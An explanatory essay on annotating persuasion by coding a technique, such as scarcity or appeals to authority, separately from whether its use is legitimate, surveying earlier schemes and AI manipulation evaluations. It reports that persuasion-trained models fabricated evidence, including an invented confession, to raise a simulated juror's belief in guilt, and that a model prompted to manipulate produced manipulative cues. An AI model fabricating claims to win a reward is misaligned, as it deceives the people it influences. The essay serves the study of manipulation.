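# Coding how an influence attempt works separately from whether it is legitimate

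## Why the name of a technique does not settle whether its use is manipulative

Most researchers who study manipulation by people or AI systems label messages using a list of techniques, such as appeals to scarcity or to what most people do. An annotator, who may be a human reader or a language model, goes through a conversation and marks each place where a listed technique appears. In a two-axis scheme, the annotator also adds a separate label for whether that particular use of the technique was legitimate.

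Two cases involving a hotel-booking assistant show why the second label might be needed. In both, a user who needs a room on Friday night asks about a particular hotel, and the assistant replies, "Only two rooms left." In the first case, the hotel does have only two rooms left. The user needs to know that and could fairly complain if the assistant withheld it. In the second, forty rooms are empty, and the operator has set the assistant to send the line because it raises bookings. Both messages use scarcity, but only the second looks manipulative, and an annotator who has only the transcript cannot tell them apart.

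### Two kinds of source list

Lists of manipulative techniques draw on two older kinds of list, which start from opposite attitudes. The first kind describes principles of influence neutrally, as regularities in behaviour that anyone may use. Cialdini's *Harnessing the Science of Persuasion* (2001), an article by a psychologist for business managers, gives six: liking, reciprocity (people repay what they receive), social proof (people follow others like themselves), consistency (people stick to commitments they have made), authority, and scarcity (things seem more valuable as they become harder to get). In one of the article's cases, stroke patients at a hospital kept abandoning their home exercises. The therapy director appealed to the staff's authority, which rested on real expertise, by hanging their diplomas and awards on the walls, and compliance rose by 34%.

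The second kind of list names faults. The Institute for Propaganda Analysis' *How to Detect Propaganda* (1937), an essay meant to help American citizens see through propaganda, names seven "devices":

- name calling
- glittering generalities (tying a programme to words like "liberty")
- transfer (borrowing the prestige of a flag or a church)
- testimonial
- plain folks
- card stacking (slanting, omitting or inventing facts)
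- band wagon

The essay's explanation of why they fool people is that they appeal to emotion rather than reason.

The two lists overlap a good deal. Band wagon is social proof. Plain folks relies on similarity, which Cialdini treats as a source of liking, and testimonial falls partly under authority and partly under social proof. But Cialdini advises managers to "use peer power whenever it's available", while the Institute warns of a device "to make us follow the crowd".

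Both sources also address when a technique is used fairly. Cialdini adds a separate condition that nobody should urge a colleague to act now unless the urgency is genuine. *The Fine Art of Propaganda* (1939) distinguishes fair from unfair uses of the Institute's own devices. A later list that borrows only the names of the techniques omits these tests.

### What happens when the lists merge

Lists for evaluating AI systems tend to mix the two kinds. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) rank a group of "manipulative strategies" near the top for risk of harm. The group includes threats, gaslighting (undermining someone's sense of reality) and social conformity pressure. The entry on conformity pressure also covers statements about what most other people do in a given situation, and it doesn't mention whether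 those statements are true. "Most guests take the airport train" would seem to qualify, even if it is true and the guest wanted to know. In the entry on promises of reward, which is in the same group, El-Sayed and colleagues do take truth into account, calling the strategy deceptive if the promise is broken but not if it is kept.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) adopted this list for a large evaluation in which a language model tried to sway participants on public policy, finance and health. It counted eight kinds of "manipulative cues" in the policy conversations. Some of the cue names are neutral about legitimacy, such as appeals to fear and appeals to guilt. Others imply that the tactic is illegitimate, such as false promises and "false urgency or scarcity". When told to use manipulative cues, the model produced at least one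 in 30.3% of its responses. When given only a covert goal and told not to deceive, it did so in 8.8%. Appeals to fear were among the most frequent cues. A model can hardly argue for flood defences without mentioning floods, so the meaning of the 8.8% figure depends on whether the judge counted accurate warnings as appeals to fear.

If the technique in the hotel pair is listed as "scarcity", the annotator flags both messages and is wrong about the honest one. If it is listed as "false scarcity", the annotator has to decide whether the claim is false, usually without seeing the hotel's inventory. One annotator may assume that the assistant has access to live data, while another may assume that booking sites exaggerate. The label does not show which assumption the annotator made.

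A judge's instructions can also push all the doubtful cases in the same direction. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) scores conversations on fifteen strategies with names like False Urgency, Authority Faking and Emotional Blackmail. Its AI judge reads the model's private reasoning as well as its replies, which helps because the reasoning may reveal a plan that the replies conceal. But under the judge's prompt, even "a seemingly neutral suggestion" counts as manipulation if the model planned it as a strategy and carried it out, and the judge should not give zeros lightly. An assistant that decides to mention the true number of rooms left, so that the user will book in time, could therefore be scored as manipulative even though it is doing its job.

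Members of the public do not find the names decisive either. In *Social Influence across conversational contexts*, Muir, Dewdney and colleagues (2025) asked 164 people in the UK to rate 40 techniques for harmfulness, covertness, and position on a scale from persuasion through manipulation to coercion. The researchers deliberately left out the details of any real conversation. The ratings formed two clusters, one persuasive and one "manipulative-coercive". For "remind of scarcity", 106 ratings fell in the persuasive cluster and 48 in the other. Ten of the 40 techniques did not clearly belong to either cluster.

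Wording seems to have mattered too. Muir and colleagues class both referring to social norms and "apply peer pressure" as social proof, but participants judged the first to be persuasion by 95 to 58 and rejected that label for the second by 127 to 27. Participants had to imagine someone who wanted their money, their unpaid work or their help with a crime, which probably made them more suspicious than a hotel guest would be. Even so, a majority classed scarcity as persuasion.

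Some names do come close to settling whether a use is manipulative, because the technique itself involves coercion or falsehood. Threats, for example, split 2 to 155 in the same data. But the name does not settle the question for the large middle group (scarcity, social proof, authority, appeals to emotion), where honest and dishonest uses share a name.

### The two-axis proposal

The proposal is to code technique and legitimacy separately. The annotator first codes the technique, describing what the message does without approving or condemning it. Both hotel messages get "scarcity". The annotator then codes legitimacy, judging whether this use meets stated criteria. A verdict such as "manipulative" comes from combining the two codes. In a crossed scheme, any technique can receive any legitimacy code. A nested scheme sorts the techniques themselves into acceptable and unacceptable, so the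 technique determines the verdict.

Three legitimacy criteria recur, and each has its own difficulties of application.

- **Truthfulness:** the message should not state or imply anything false.
- **Respect for rational agency:** the message should leave the target, the person whose mind or choice is at stake, able to weigh reasons and decide on them.
- **Alignment with the target's interests:** what the message steers the target towards should be good for the target, and not only for whoever sends it.

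Truthfulness alone would be enough for the hotel pair, but it is not enough in general. In one of Cialdini's stories, a vice president at a textile company wanted public commitments from department heads. He would catch them at the busiest moment of the day, describe his plan in exhausting detail, and then ask whether he could count on their support. They said yes to get him out of the office, and later did nothing. He was using consistency, a technique the article recommends. His approach did not depend on a lie, but it denied the department heads a fair chance to think, which is the concern of the second criterion. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) similarly distinguishes persuasion, which can work through reasons that a person can consciously evaluate, from manipulation, which often gets past that scrutiny.

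The third criterion concerns where the influence leads. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), which presents a taxonomy of emotional manipulation by chatbots, treats this as a separate stage. It first classifies whether something is manipulation, then considers whether it is wrong, partly by whether the user benefits. On that view, a manipulative message could still be legitimate. The criteria also correspond to two kinds of harm that Akbulut and colleagues distinguish. Process harm comes from the way someone is influenced, which is roughly what the first two criteria cover. Outcome harm comes from what the person ends up believing or doing, and it depends on whether the attempt succeeds and whether the change is bad for them.

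### Technique and mechanism

A technique is something annotators can see in the text, such as the assistant writing that two rooms were left. A mechanism is the psychological process through which those words are supposed to work, and annotators have to infer it.

Scarcity shows why a technique's name is a poor guide to whether its use is manipulative. Rhoads and Cialdini, in *The Business of Influence*, attribute scarcity's power to two processes. One is a mental shortcut in which people take rarity as a sign of quality, because rare things are often good. In an experiment they describe, people tasted cookies from a jar of ten or a jar of two. All the cookies came from the same box, but people with the jar of two rated them as more desirable and thought they would sell for more. The other process is reactance, the urge to keep a freedom that seems threatened. After Miami banned phosphate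 detergents, consumers there rated them more highly than consumers in Tampa, who could still buy them, and even believed that they poured more easily. Rhoads and Cialdini add that people rarely recognise reactance in themselves, because they notice only that they want the thing and then find merits in it to explain why.

The hotel guest might respond to "only two rooms left" in either of these ways. A third guest might, without any bias, need a room, work out that waiting is risky, and book. The transcript looks the same in all three cases. Asking the guest might not help much, if people are as poor at spotting reactance as Rhoads and Cialdini think. So when a technique code mentions a mechanism, it records a presumption from the research literature about how such messages usually work, not what happened in this guest's head.

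This also means that a use is not illegitimate just because its mechanism is a bias. True scarcity can set off reactance just as false scarcity can, so judging by mechanism alone would make both hotel messages illegitimate.

The terms are easy to confuse. El-Sayed and colleagues define mechanisms as psychological processes that explain mental and behavioural phenomena, but later in the paper they use the word for a model's "functionalities and attributes". Their table of mechanisms includes personalisation, which is something a system does, and "manipulative strategies", which is already a judgement about legitimacy.

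### What agreement between annotators measures

Evaluators want two annotators who read the same message to give it the same label. If annotators often disagree, a figure like 8.8% partly depends on who labeled the messages. Agreement also matters when a language model does the labeling (an LLM judge), because evaluators usually check its labels against human ones. Akbulut and colleagues collected 5,401 annotations from crowd-workers, and more from experts and their own team, for this purpose. If the human labels conflict, it is unclear which ones the judge should match.

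The simplest measure is the share of messages on which two annotators agree, but when the label is rare, this share can be high even if they disagree on most of the messages that either of them flags. Suppose two annotators read 100 messages and each flags 10 as manipulative, with 5 flagged by both. They agree on 90 of the 100 messages, because neither flagged 85 of them, but they agree on only a third of the 15 that at least one of them flagged.

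Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two annotators who each flagged 10% of messages at random would both flag a given message 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both pass over it 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so they would agree 82% of the time by chance. With observed agreement of 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

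Krippendorff's alpha addresses the same question by measuring disagreement. It divides the annotators' observed disagreement by the disagreement expected if labels were assigned to messages at random, then subtracts the result from one. It can handle more than two annotators, missing labels, and graded scales on which small disagreements should count less than large ones. In this example, alpha is about 0.45.

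Neither coefficient shows that the labels are right. Two annotators told to flag every mention of limited supply will both flag the honest hotel message, giving a kappa of 1 even though both are wrong. Consistency between people and an AI judge is limited in the same way as evidence. Yue and colleagues report a correlation of 0.459 between their judge's total scores and those of human annotators, and take it as support for the judge's reliability. A correlation shows only that two sets of scores tend to rise and fall together, which is weaker than agreement. Because the judge and the annotators used the same fifteen strategy definitions, even a much higher correlation could not show that the definitions separate honest uses from dishonest ones.

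Splitting the label at least helps to locate a disagreement. When two annotators differ over "false urgency", they may disagree about whether the message urges haste or about whether the deadline is real. A single kappa cannot distinguish these disagreements, but using two codes gives each its own kappa. For the hotel messages, annotators can agree on the technique from the transcript alone, but to agree on legitimacy for good reasons, they also need to know how many rooms the hotel has.

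## Earlier schemes that judge a technique and its use separately

Bioethicists and philosophers of argument separated technique from legitimacy long before anyone labeled chatbot transcripts. The bioethicists asked when a doctor may frighten a patient, and the philosophers asked when it is reasonable to take an expert's word. Their schemes differ in what each axis records and in who judges, and some separate the two axes less than they first appear to.

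### The same questions for every technique

In 1986, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King divided influence into rational persuasion, coercion, and manipulation, which covered everything in between. Bioethicists used to sort influence this way and usually judged it by its category, treating persuasion as always permissible and coercion as almost never permissible. Blumenthal-Barby (2012), in *Between Reason and Coercion*, objected that manipulation was far too broad a category to judge as a whole. It included a professor who offers extra credit for attending a lecture and a husband who flatters his partner after a hard day.

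She therefore dropped the word "manipulation" and called most of the middle ground "nonargumentative influence", which she divided into two kinds. Reason-bypassing influence, such as defaults and framing, works around people's reasoning, often without their noticing. Reason-countering influence works against their reasoning through desire, emotion or social pressure, and people usually notice it. The labels are purely descriptive, and the same technique, such as an appeal to social norms, can receive either one depending on context. Telling people that 86% of the population wears seat belts bypasses reason if it primes them without their awareness. A boss who announces a day for wearing "I got my flu shot" stickers counters reason, because the staff feel the pressure. The first axis here therefore records a presumed mechanism, and an annotator would have to guess how much the target noticed.

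The moral judgement comes from six questions. Three concern the target's autonomy:

- Does the influence significantly block or burden the person's options?
- Does the person know that someone is influencing them on purpose, and how?
- What does the person think of being influenced in this way in this setting, or what would they think if they knew?

The other three concern the relationship:

- What could the person reasonably expect from this influencer?
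- What obligations does the influencer have, such as a duty to foster the person's autonomy?
- Would the attempt damage the relationship by implying a lack of respect?

In one of Blumenthal-Barby's examples, two doctors show the same patient the same vivid video of what might happen without surgery. One doctor cares about the patient and thinks a video will convey the stakes better than talk, while the other thinks the patient is an idiot who responds only to fear. The patient senses each doctor's attitude, and Blumenthal-Barby objects only to the contemptuous doctor. She also expects most people to accept a shop display that draws the eye to expensive goods, and to mind more when a physician picks the statistic most likely to get a patient to take a drug. A hotel-booking assistant falls somewhere between the shopkeeper and the physician, and annotators who place it differently will expect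 different levels of candour from it.

The question about the person's attitude is hard to apply because the answer can depend on how someone describes the influence. Suppose a physician quotes survival rates instead of death rates to get a patient's consent to surgery. The patient may reject this if told it was done "to make you more likely to consent", but accept it if told it was done "to avoid frightening you, because surgery seemed to fit your values". Two annotators who agree on every fact could therefore code the patient's attitude differently.

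Blumenthal-Barby's scheme separates type from acceptability for nonargumentative influence, where any type can be acceptable or unacceptable. She leaves the standard verdicts on argument and force largely unchanged. She sets aside whether the influence has a good aim, since people object to these methods even when it does. She gives no rule for combining the answers. A threat to autonomy counts against an attempt, but other considerations can outweigh it.

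Baker and Martinson (2001), in *The TARES Test*, also ask the same questions about every technique, but they have no separate axis for technique. Their test, meant for advertisers and public relations practitioners, attaches one principle to each of five elements of a persuasive act, and a message has to satisfy all five. The message should be truthful, the persuader authentic, and the appeal equitable. The persuader should also respect the audience and act responsibly towards society.

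They use "truthfulness" to mean more than literal accuracy. One of their cautionary cases is Profile bread, whose advertisements implied that it could help people lose weight because it had fewer calories than other breads. It had the same number of calories per ounce, but its slices were thinner.

In the TARES test, persuaders judge their own message by working through tables of questions before sending it. Only the persuader can answer some of these questions, such as "Do I personally believe in this product" or whether they would recommend it to people they love. Lee and Cheng's *Assessing the TARES as an Ethical Model for Antismoking Ads* nevertheless applied the test from outside, through a content analysis of 826 television advertisements. Outside coders can record how sincere an advertisement looks, but that isn't what Baker and Martinson wanted persuaders to ask themselves. When a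 language model wrote the message, it is unclear what the question about belief would mean.

### Questions fitted to the technique

Douglas Walton, a Canadian philosopher of argument, instead gave each technique its own test. His argumentation schemes are common patterns of everyday reasoning, such as arguing from an analogy or from what most people think. Each comes with a list of critical questions. The pattern in *Appeal to Expert Opinion* (1997) is roughly that if an expert in some field asserts a claim within that field, the claim is plausibly true. Walton thought the appeal to authority was often reasonable, although logic textbooks had often treated it as a fallacy. He thought the critical questions could separate good uses from bad ones.

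Suppose a user who sleeps badly asks a shopping assistant for advice, and it replies, "Dr Osei, an expert on this, recommends magnesium for insomnia." The technique code is "appeal to authority". The table applies Walton's six questions to the reply under two invented sets of facts.

| Critical question | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| How credible is Osei as an expert? | A respected cardiologist | The head of a sleep clinic |
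| Is Osei an expert in the right field? | No | Yes |
| What did Osei actually say? | That a few patients who lacked magnesium slept better with it | That magnesium is worth trying for insomnia |
| Is Osei a trustworthy source? | A supplement maker pays Osei | Osei has no such ties |
| Do other experts agree? | Most sleep specialists do not | Most do |
| Does Osei have evidence? | Patients' stories | Controlled trials |

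Under a crossed scheme, the appeal does badly in case A and well in case B, although the words and the technique code are the same. Asking separate questions also shows where an appeal goes wrong. One annotator might reject case A because of the misquotation and another because of the payment, and a single label such as "false authority" would hide the difference. Neither fault is visible in the transcript, so both annotators would have had to look Osei up.

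The critical questions test the argument, though, and reveal little about the conduct of whoever makes it. An assistant that misstated Osei's view by accident does as badly on the third question as one whose operator told it to misquote. The questions also don't cover the target's interests. In case B, the appeal to Osei would pass even if the user had kidney disease, which can make magnesium supplements dangerous. Used as a legitimacy code, Walton's questions would roughly cover truthfulness but leave out most of the other two criteria.

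Walton meant the questions mainly for the person hearing the argument, who can raise them in conversation. If the arguer cannot answer a good question, the claim is no longer presumed true, at least for now. An annotator who reads the transcript afterwards can't ask Dr Osei's promoter anything, and has to decide how to count an unanswered question. The method also applies only to arguments, so it can't assess a preselected checkbox, which has no premises to question.

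### Crossing modes of thinking with transparency

Preselected options are a standard example of a nudge, which the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein define as a way of steering people without forbidding any option or significantly changing their incentives. Critics complained that nudges manipulate choice. Hansen and Jespersen (2013) replied in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* that only some do, and offered two distinctions for identifying which.

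The first distinction is whether a nudge engages reflective thinking. All nudges act on automatic thinking, but only some then engage reflective thinking as well. Smaller plates in a cafeteria lead people to eat less without deciding to. A picture of a fly in a urinal catches a man's eye, and he then decides to aim at it. The second distinction is whether a nudge is transparent, meaning that the people it affects could reasonably be expected to work out, as a result of it, the intention behind it and the means it uses. Combining these distinctions gives four cells, shown here with Hansen and Jespersen's labels and some of their examples.

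| | Transparent | Non-transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective thinking | "Transparent facilitation of consistent choice": the fly; footprints leading to the stairs | "Manipulation of choice": framing the risks of a treatment to favour one option |
| Automatic thinking | "Transparent influence" of behaviour: calming music as passengers board a plane; switching printers to double-sided by default | "Non-transparent manipulation of behavior": smaller plates; making organ donation opt-out |

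(Journals later retracted more than a dozen papers by Brian Wansink, the researcher behind the plate-size work, but the example still shows what belongs in the cell.)

Changes of default appear in both the transparent and the non-transparent columns. Office workers notice at once when the printer starts using both sides of the paper, while few citizens ever think about the default on a donor register. Technique and transparency can therefore vary separately, and the scheme labels an attempt "manipulation" for its lack of transparency, whatever the technique.

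Even that label does not mean a nudge is forbidden. Hansen and Jespersen use the cells to assign duties to the policymaker, who is the judge in this scheme. For transparent nudges on automatic behaviour, the policymaker should be able to defend the nudge publicly and give people an easy way to complain. For non-transparent ones, the policymaker should actively disclose the nudge and perhaps get people's general consent. For example, an employer who shrinks the cafeteria plates should tell staff what is changing and why.

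A technique can be transparent without being truthful. Road planners in Philadelphia painted illusions of speed bumps on a half-mile stretch of road, and within a month the average speed fell from 38 to 23 miles per hour. Hansen and Jespersen treat the illusions as transparent because drivers see through them as soon as they have passed. But the paint works by making drivers briefly believe in a bump that isn't there, so an annotator using truthfulness as the criterion would probably rate it lower.

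The matrix also leaves out whether a nudge serves the people it steers. Hansen and Jespersen treat this as a separate issue. They note that Thaler signs copies of his book with "nudge for good", which would be unnecessary advice if nudges were good by nature. The first axis can also be hard to apply because it depends on what goes on in someone's head. Hansen and Jespersen admit that some nudges are hard to place, and that nobody has yet tested their account of the fly with a brain scanner.

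### Lists of designs that are already under suspicion

In 2010 the designer Harry Brignull coined the term "dark patterns" for website and app tricks that get people to do things they didn't mean to, such as signing up for something. Mathur, Mayer and Kshirsagar (2021), in *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?*, reviewed the academic literature that followed, along with some laws and regulators' reports, and found 19 definitions that did not agree. Ten did not mention benefit or harm, and eight did not mention any role for the designer.

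Several authors had also listed patterns that did not fit their own definitions. One group defined dark patterns as deceptive but included nagging, which need not deceive anyone. Brignull called them tricks but included "confirmshaming", where the button for declining an offer makes the user feel guilty. That is unpleasant but hides nothing. One would expect such mismatches when a single label is used both to describe a design and to condemn it.

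Mathur, Mayer and Kshirsagar separate describing a design from judging it. They describe designs using six attributes. Designs that are asymmetric, restrictive or covert, or that treat groups of users differently, alter the user's choices, while designs that deceive or hide information alter what the user knows. Their four grounds for objecting to a design are individual welfare, collective welfare, regulatory objectives and individual autonomy. A researcher picks a ground and then looks for relevant evidence. On welfare grounds, for example, the researcher would need to show that a design benefits the designer at the user's expense, perhaps because the user loses money or privacy.

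Their table of patterns supports the idea that the name of a technique is rarely enough to judge its use. Confirmshaming always places an unequal burden on one of the choices. But scarcity can have any of three attributes and need not have any of them, so someone has to read the particular message to see which apply.

However, the descriptive side is less neutral than it sounds. A restrictive design is one that removes choices that "should be available to users", so an annotator has to decide what users are owed before applying the label. The term "dark patterns" is also negative from the start, as *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025) points out. An earlier survey of shopping websites found that over 40% of countdown timers either reset when they ran out or made no difference to the offer. Some of the rest may have marked real deadlines, but an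 honest timer doesn't fit naturally in a list of dark patterns. The scheme allows for different objections to the same pattern on different sites, but it has no code for a use that raises no objection.

Ahuja, Gunawan and colleagues (2026) offer a partial remedy in *Dark Patterns and the EU Digital Services Act*. They map 59 known patterns onto the three kinds of autonomy violation that the Act prohibits: deception, manipulation, and the distortion or impairment of choice. This moves towards a nested scheme because it ties types of pattern to types of wrong. But they also identify eight design factors that help determine when a pattern violates autonomy, so the judgement still depends partly on the particular design.

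### Sorting first and judging by category

El-Sayed and colleagues, whose list of manipulative strategies Akbulut and colleagues later adopted, start by dividing persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation, a starting point Blumenthal-Barby rejected. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making.

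The two classes differ in the harms they can do. El-Sayed and colleagues hold that manipulation always involves process harm, in the form of damage to the person's autonomy or cognitive integrity, and that rational persuasion never does. Either class can cause outcome harm. An AI system might give someone perfectly good reasons to eat more healthily, and the person might go on to develop an eating disorder. It might also manipulate someone into attacking another person, which would be a process harm and an outcome harm together. (The EU AI Act's ban on manipulative systems, as proposed, asks about both.)

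The design is therefore nested. Once an annotator classes a message as manipulative, it counts as causing process harm, whatever the facts of the case. El-Sayed and colleagues allow that other moral considerations can outweigh this wrong, but they still consider it a wrong.

El-Sayed and colleagues borrow the terms "reason-bypassing" and "reason-countering" from Blumenthal-Barby, who introduced them as neutral descriptions and argued that influence of either kind may leave autonomy intact. In El-Sayed and colleagues' scheme, they are the two forms of manipulation, and bypassing or countering someone's reasoning is itself the process harm. An annotator who labels a message "reason-countering" therefore condemns it under their scheme but not under Blumenthal-Barby's.

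The nested design has practical advantages. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that outcome harms depend heavily on context. For example, encouraging a user to track calories may help one person and endanger another who is already underweight. Process harm, as they define it, can be assessed without knowing who the user is. They also think people agree more widely that manipulation is wrong than about which outcomes are bad. A developer can therefore list mechanisms and prompt or train a language model to detect them, which would be much harder if every judgement required facts about the user's life.

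The honest hotel message is hard to classify under these definitions. "Only two rooms left" fits the definition of rational persuasion because it is a relevant fact, but it also fits at least part of the definition of manipulation if it works through a bias toward scarce things, as it may. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice. They give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound evidence for exercise and shames the client's body in the same pitch.

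El-Sayed and colleagues' list of mechanisms is also less strictly nested than the split above it. The list covers persuasion as a whole, and they rank its six groups of mechanisms by risk of process harm, from deception and manipulative strategies at the top to personalisation at the bottom. Personalisation ranks lowest because a system can tailor good reasons, for example by telling a hurried traveller that the train is fast and an environmentally minded one that it is clean. Groups in between, such as trust-building and changes to the choice environment, have some uses that they consider manipulative and others that they do not, so someone still has to examine each case.

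### Judging types and judging instances

| Scheme | First axis | Second axis | Who judges | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal-Barby | How the influence relates to reasoning | Autonomy and relationship | An ethicist or policymaker | Crossed, except for argument and force |
| Baker and Martinson | None | Five principles | The persuader | Legitimacy axis only |
| Walton | Form of argument | Critical questions for that form | The listener | Crossed |
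| Hansen and Jespersen | Automatic or reflective thinking | Transparency | The policymaker | Crossed |
| Mathur, Mayer and Kshirsagar | Attributes of the design | Grounds for objecting | A researcher | Crossed, but every pattern is suspect |
| El-Sayed and colleagues | Rational or manipulative, then the mechanism | Process harm | A developer or a classifier | Nested |

All of these schemes except the TARES test let someone describe how an attempt works without first deciding whether it leads to a good outcome. They differ in whether they judge types of technique or individual uses. El-Sayed and colleagues mostly judge types, so gaslighting counts as harmful wherever it appears. Judging types is consistent and takes little effort, and a developer can do it before any user has seen the system. It probably loses little for gaslighting or threats, but it gives honest and dishonest uses of scarcity,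 authority and social norms the same code. Walton, Blumenthal-Barby, and Baker and Martinson judge individual uses, which can separate the honest from the dishonest but requires facts that a transcript often lacks.

The instance being judged can also vary in size. Hansen and Jespersen judge a policy, such as one change to a donor register that affects a whole population. Blumenthal-Barby faced the same issue with frightening pictures on cigarette packets. Autonomy belongs to individuals, and some smokers will always reject the government's methods, so she asked only whether most people would endorse them.

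Annotators can judge a conversation with an AI system by its individual messages or by the operator's instruction behind them, and the two judgments may conflict. Suppose a hotel operator has set the assistant to tell every guest that only two rooms are left, which is true on a few nights a year. An annotator who codes each message for truthfulness would pass it on those nights, while one who codes the instruction would fail it every night.

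## Coding the technique in neutral terms

Annotators need a codebook that defines each technique code and explains when to apply it, whether they judge single messages or the instruction behind them. Neutral definitions are hard to write because the lists that codebook writers borrow from often include judgements about the techniques.

### Building a codebook for charity appeals

For *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026), Petrova, Sokol and State built a codebook for 1,017 online conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate part of their pay to Save the Children. An earlier team had labeled some of these conversations with ten strategies. Petrova and colleagues wanted finer labels to test which strategies were correlated with donations.

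They first collected 45 candidate strategies from Cialdini's principles, Gerald Marwell and David Schmitt's 1967 list of 16 ways to gain compliance, and research on fear appeals, framing and emotional manipulation. A trial round of annotation showed that several candidates were hard to tell apart, especially appeals to morality and appeals to values. They then merged and refined the labels into 41 strategies in 11 categories, each with a definition, a list of typical markers, and decision rules.

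They also wrote nine labels for turns that do not persuade, such as greetings and acknowledgements. Without these labels, an annotator would have had to assign a technique to every turn. Their main annotator, a language model, gave them to 44% of the persuaders' turns.

The model chose a category first and then a strategy within it, so the placement of each strategy mattered. In one example of guilt induction, a persuader wrote that children were dying of hunger every minute and asked, "Don't you want to help stop that?" Petrova and colleagues call guilt induction "psychologically manipulative" and could have grouped it with threats for that reason, but they put it under norms, morality and values because it works through moral obligation rather than direct coercion. This seems right for a technique code, because annotators can use the label whether or not they think the question was fair.

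Petrova and colleagues were less careful elsewhere. They kept the labels "Emotional Manipulation", "Bait-and-switch" and "Pretexting" in the final list, although the main model used them only five times in 10,600 turns. They also describe urgency and scarcity, along with threats and pressure, as "overtly coercive", so the honest hotel message would fall into a category they consider coercive.

### Taking the judgement out of a definition

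In *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages*, Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) use 25 techniques to annotate parliamentary debates in Bulgarian and Polish and social media posts in Russian. Their label for appeals to authority explicitly covers both valid and invalid authorities, and their label for attacks on reputation applies whether or not the claims are true. To illustrate appeals to popularity, they quote a Bulgarian speaker who cited a poll in which 78% of citizens opposed sending weapons to Ukraine. An annotator can code that speech as an appeal to popularity without looking up the poll.

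Their definition of an appeal to pity, by contrast, requires the annotator to find a fault before applying the label, because it covers evoking pity or guilt to distract the audience from the evidence. Their example is an argument that a jury must acquit because the defendant's ten children would otherwise lose a parent. The appeal is out of place there because the children have no bearing on whether the defendant committed the crime, but a judge choosing a sentence might properly consider them. A neutral definition would be "describes someone's suffering or need to win agreement", and annotators would judge relevance under the legitimacy code.

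The same treatment works for some of the fallacies on the list:

- A "false dilemma" presents two options as the only ones, and fails on truthfulness if there are others.
- A "strawman" restates an opponent's position, and fails on truthfulness if the restatement is wrong.

Coding the technique in neutral terms is useful because it keeps honest uses in the data. If an evaluator codes every appeal to scarcity, they can work out what share were false and whether that share is higher for one model than another. Coding only "false scarcity" would give them the number of false appeals but not the total needed to calculate that share.

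### When the definition assumes the use is legitimate

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) decided whether each strategy was legitimate before they saw any messages. They trained small language models to act as prosecutors in mock trials based on historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, and rewarded them for raising a simulated juror's belief in the defendant's guilt. They wanted to know whether this training would teach the models to persuade by worse means. It did, and the number of fabricated claims per trial rose more than fourfold.

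To measure this, they sorted 42 strategies in advance:

- 31 are "aligned", including logical appeals, social proof, scarcity, time pressure, and appeals to guilt or fear.
- Four are "distortive": false information, misrepresentation, false promises and rumours.
- Seven are "coercive", including threats, forcing someone to conform through group pressure, and dictating what the listener should believe.

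This is a nested scheme, since labelling a strategy also settles whether it is legitimate. That suited Wei and colleagues, who could also train models with a penalty for using any of the 11 misaligned strategies. But the scheme works only if every use of an aligned strategy is acceptable. They ensure this for social proof by defining it as highlighting what the majority does or believes, "assuming it's accurate and beneficial". That condition contains two of the three legitimacy criteria, truthfulness and the target's interests.

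Suppose a hotel assistant tells a guest that nine in ten guests add breakfast, when the real figure is three in ten. If the annotator strictly applies the condition that requires social proof to be accurate, they have to code this message as "false information" instead. That verdict is right, but the record doesn't show that the message relied on what other people do.

Now suppose nine in ten guests really add breakfast, but this guest has to leave at five in the morning, before the kitchen opens. None of the 42 labels fits the claim well. It is accurate, so it isn't false information, but it doesn't benefit this guest, so it isn't social proof on the strict reading either.

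An annotator could also read "assuming" as an instruction to take accuracy for granted. The false claim would then count as both social proof and false information. The study's AI judge probably came closer to this reading. It assessed each strategy separately, and for most of them, including social proof, it received the prosecutor's argument but not the case evidence.

In a two-axis scheme, the annotator should code both breakfast messages as social proof, which only requires the codebook writer to delete the condition. The legitimacy code then records that the first message fails on truthfulness and the second on the guest's interests.

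Most of the other aligned definitions have no such condition. Wei and colleagues define supply scarcity as creating a sense of shortage to increase demand or pressure, which covers the hotel with forty empty rooms. An annotator would record the lie only by also applying the label "false information". Wei and colleagues therefore treat scarcity as acceptable by default, while Petrova and colleagues treat it as overtly coercive. The two groups would probably agree on which messages mention scarcity, and a neutral label would let them record that.

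Sorting techniques by legitimacy in advance also puts similar definitions in opposite categories. Wei and colleagues mention "negative consequences" in their definitions of both negative emotion appeals, which they class as aligned, and threats, which they class as coercive. A doctor's warning that smoking will shorten a patient's life fits both definitions. It would be better to define a threat by whether the speaker proposes to cause the bad consequence, because an annotator can usually see that in the text.

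"False information" is arguably not a technique. In one of the mock trials, a trained model invented a handwritten confession and surveillance footage from a pub, although the case was at least a century old. The technique was citing documents and physical evidence, and the criterion it failed was truthfulness. The label "false information" shows that the model made something up, but not how the invention was supposed to persuade anyone.

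### Rewriting the eight manipulative cues

The eight cues that Akbulut and colleagues used at Google DeepMind need the same work, partly because their names and definitions do not always match. The definition of "false urgency or scarcity" covers pressuring someone to decide by emphasising a short timeframe or creating a sense of scarcity. It doesn't require the claim to be false, so a judge following it could flag the honest hotel message.

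"Appeal to fear" has the opposite problem. The name is neutral, but the definition requires exaggerated or invented dangers. An accurate flood warning should therefore not count, if the judge applied the definition and knew how large the risk was.

The table splits each cue into a neutral technique and the criterion that a bad use would fail. The last column shows whether the original definition already includes the failure.

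| Cue | Neutral technique | Criterion that a bad use fails | Failure in the original definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
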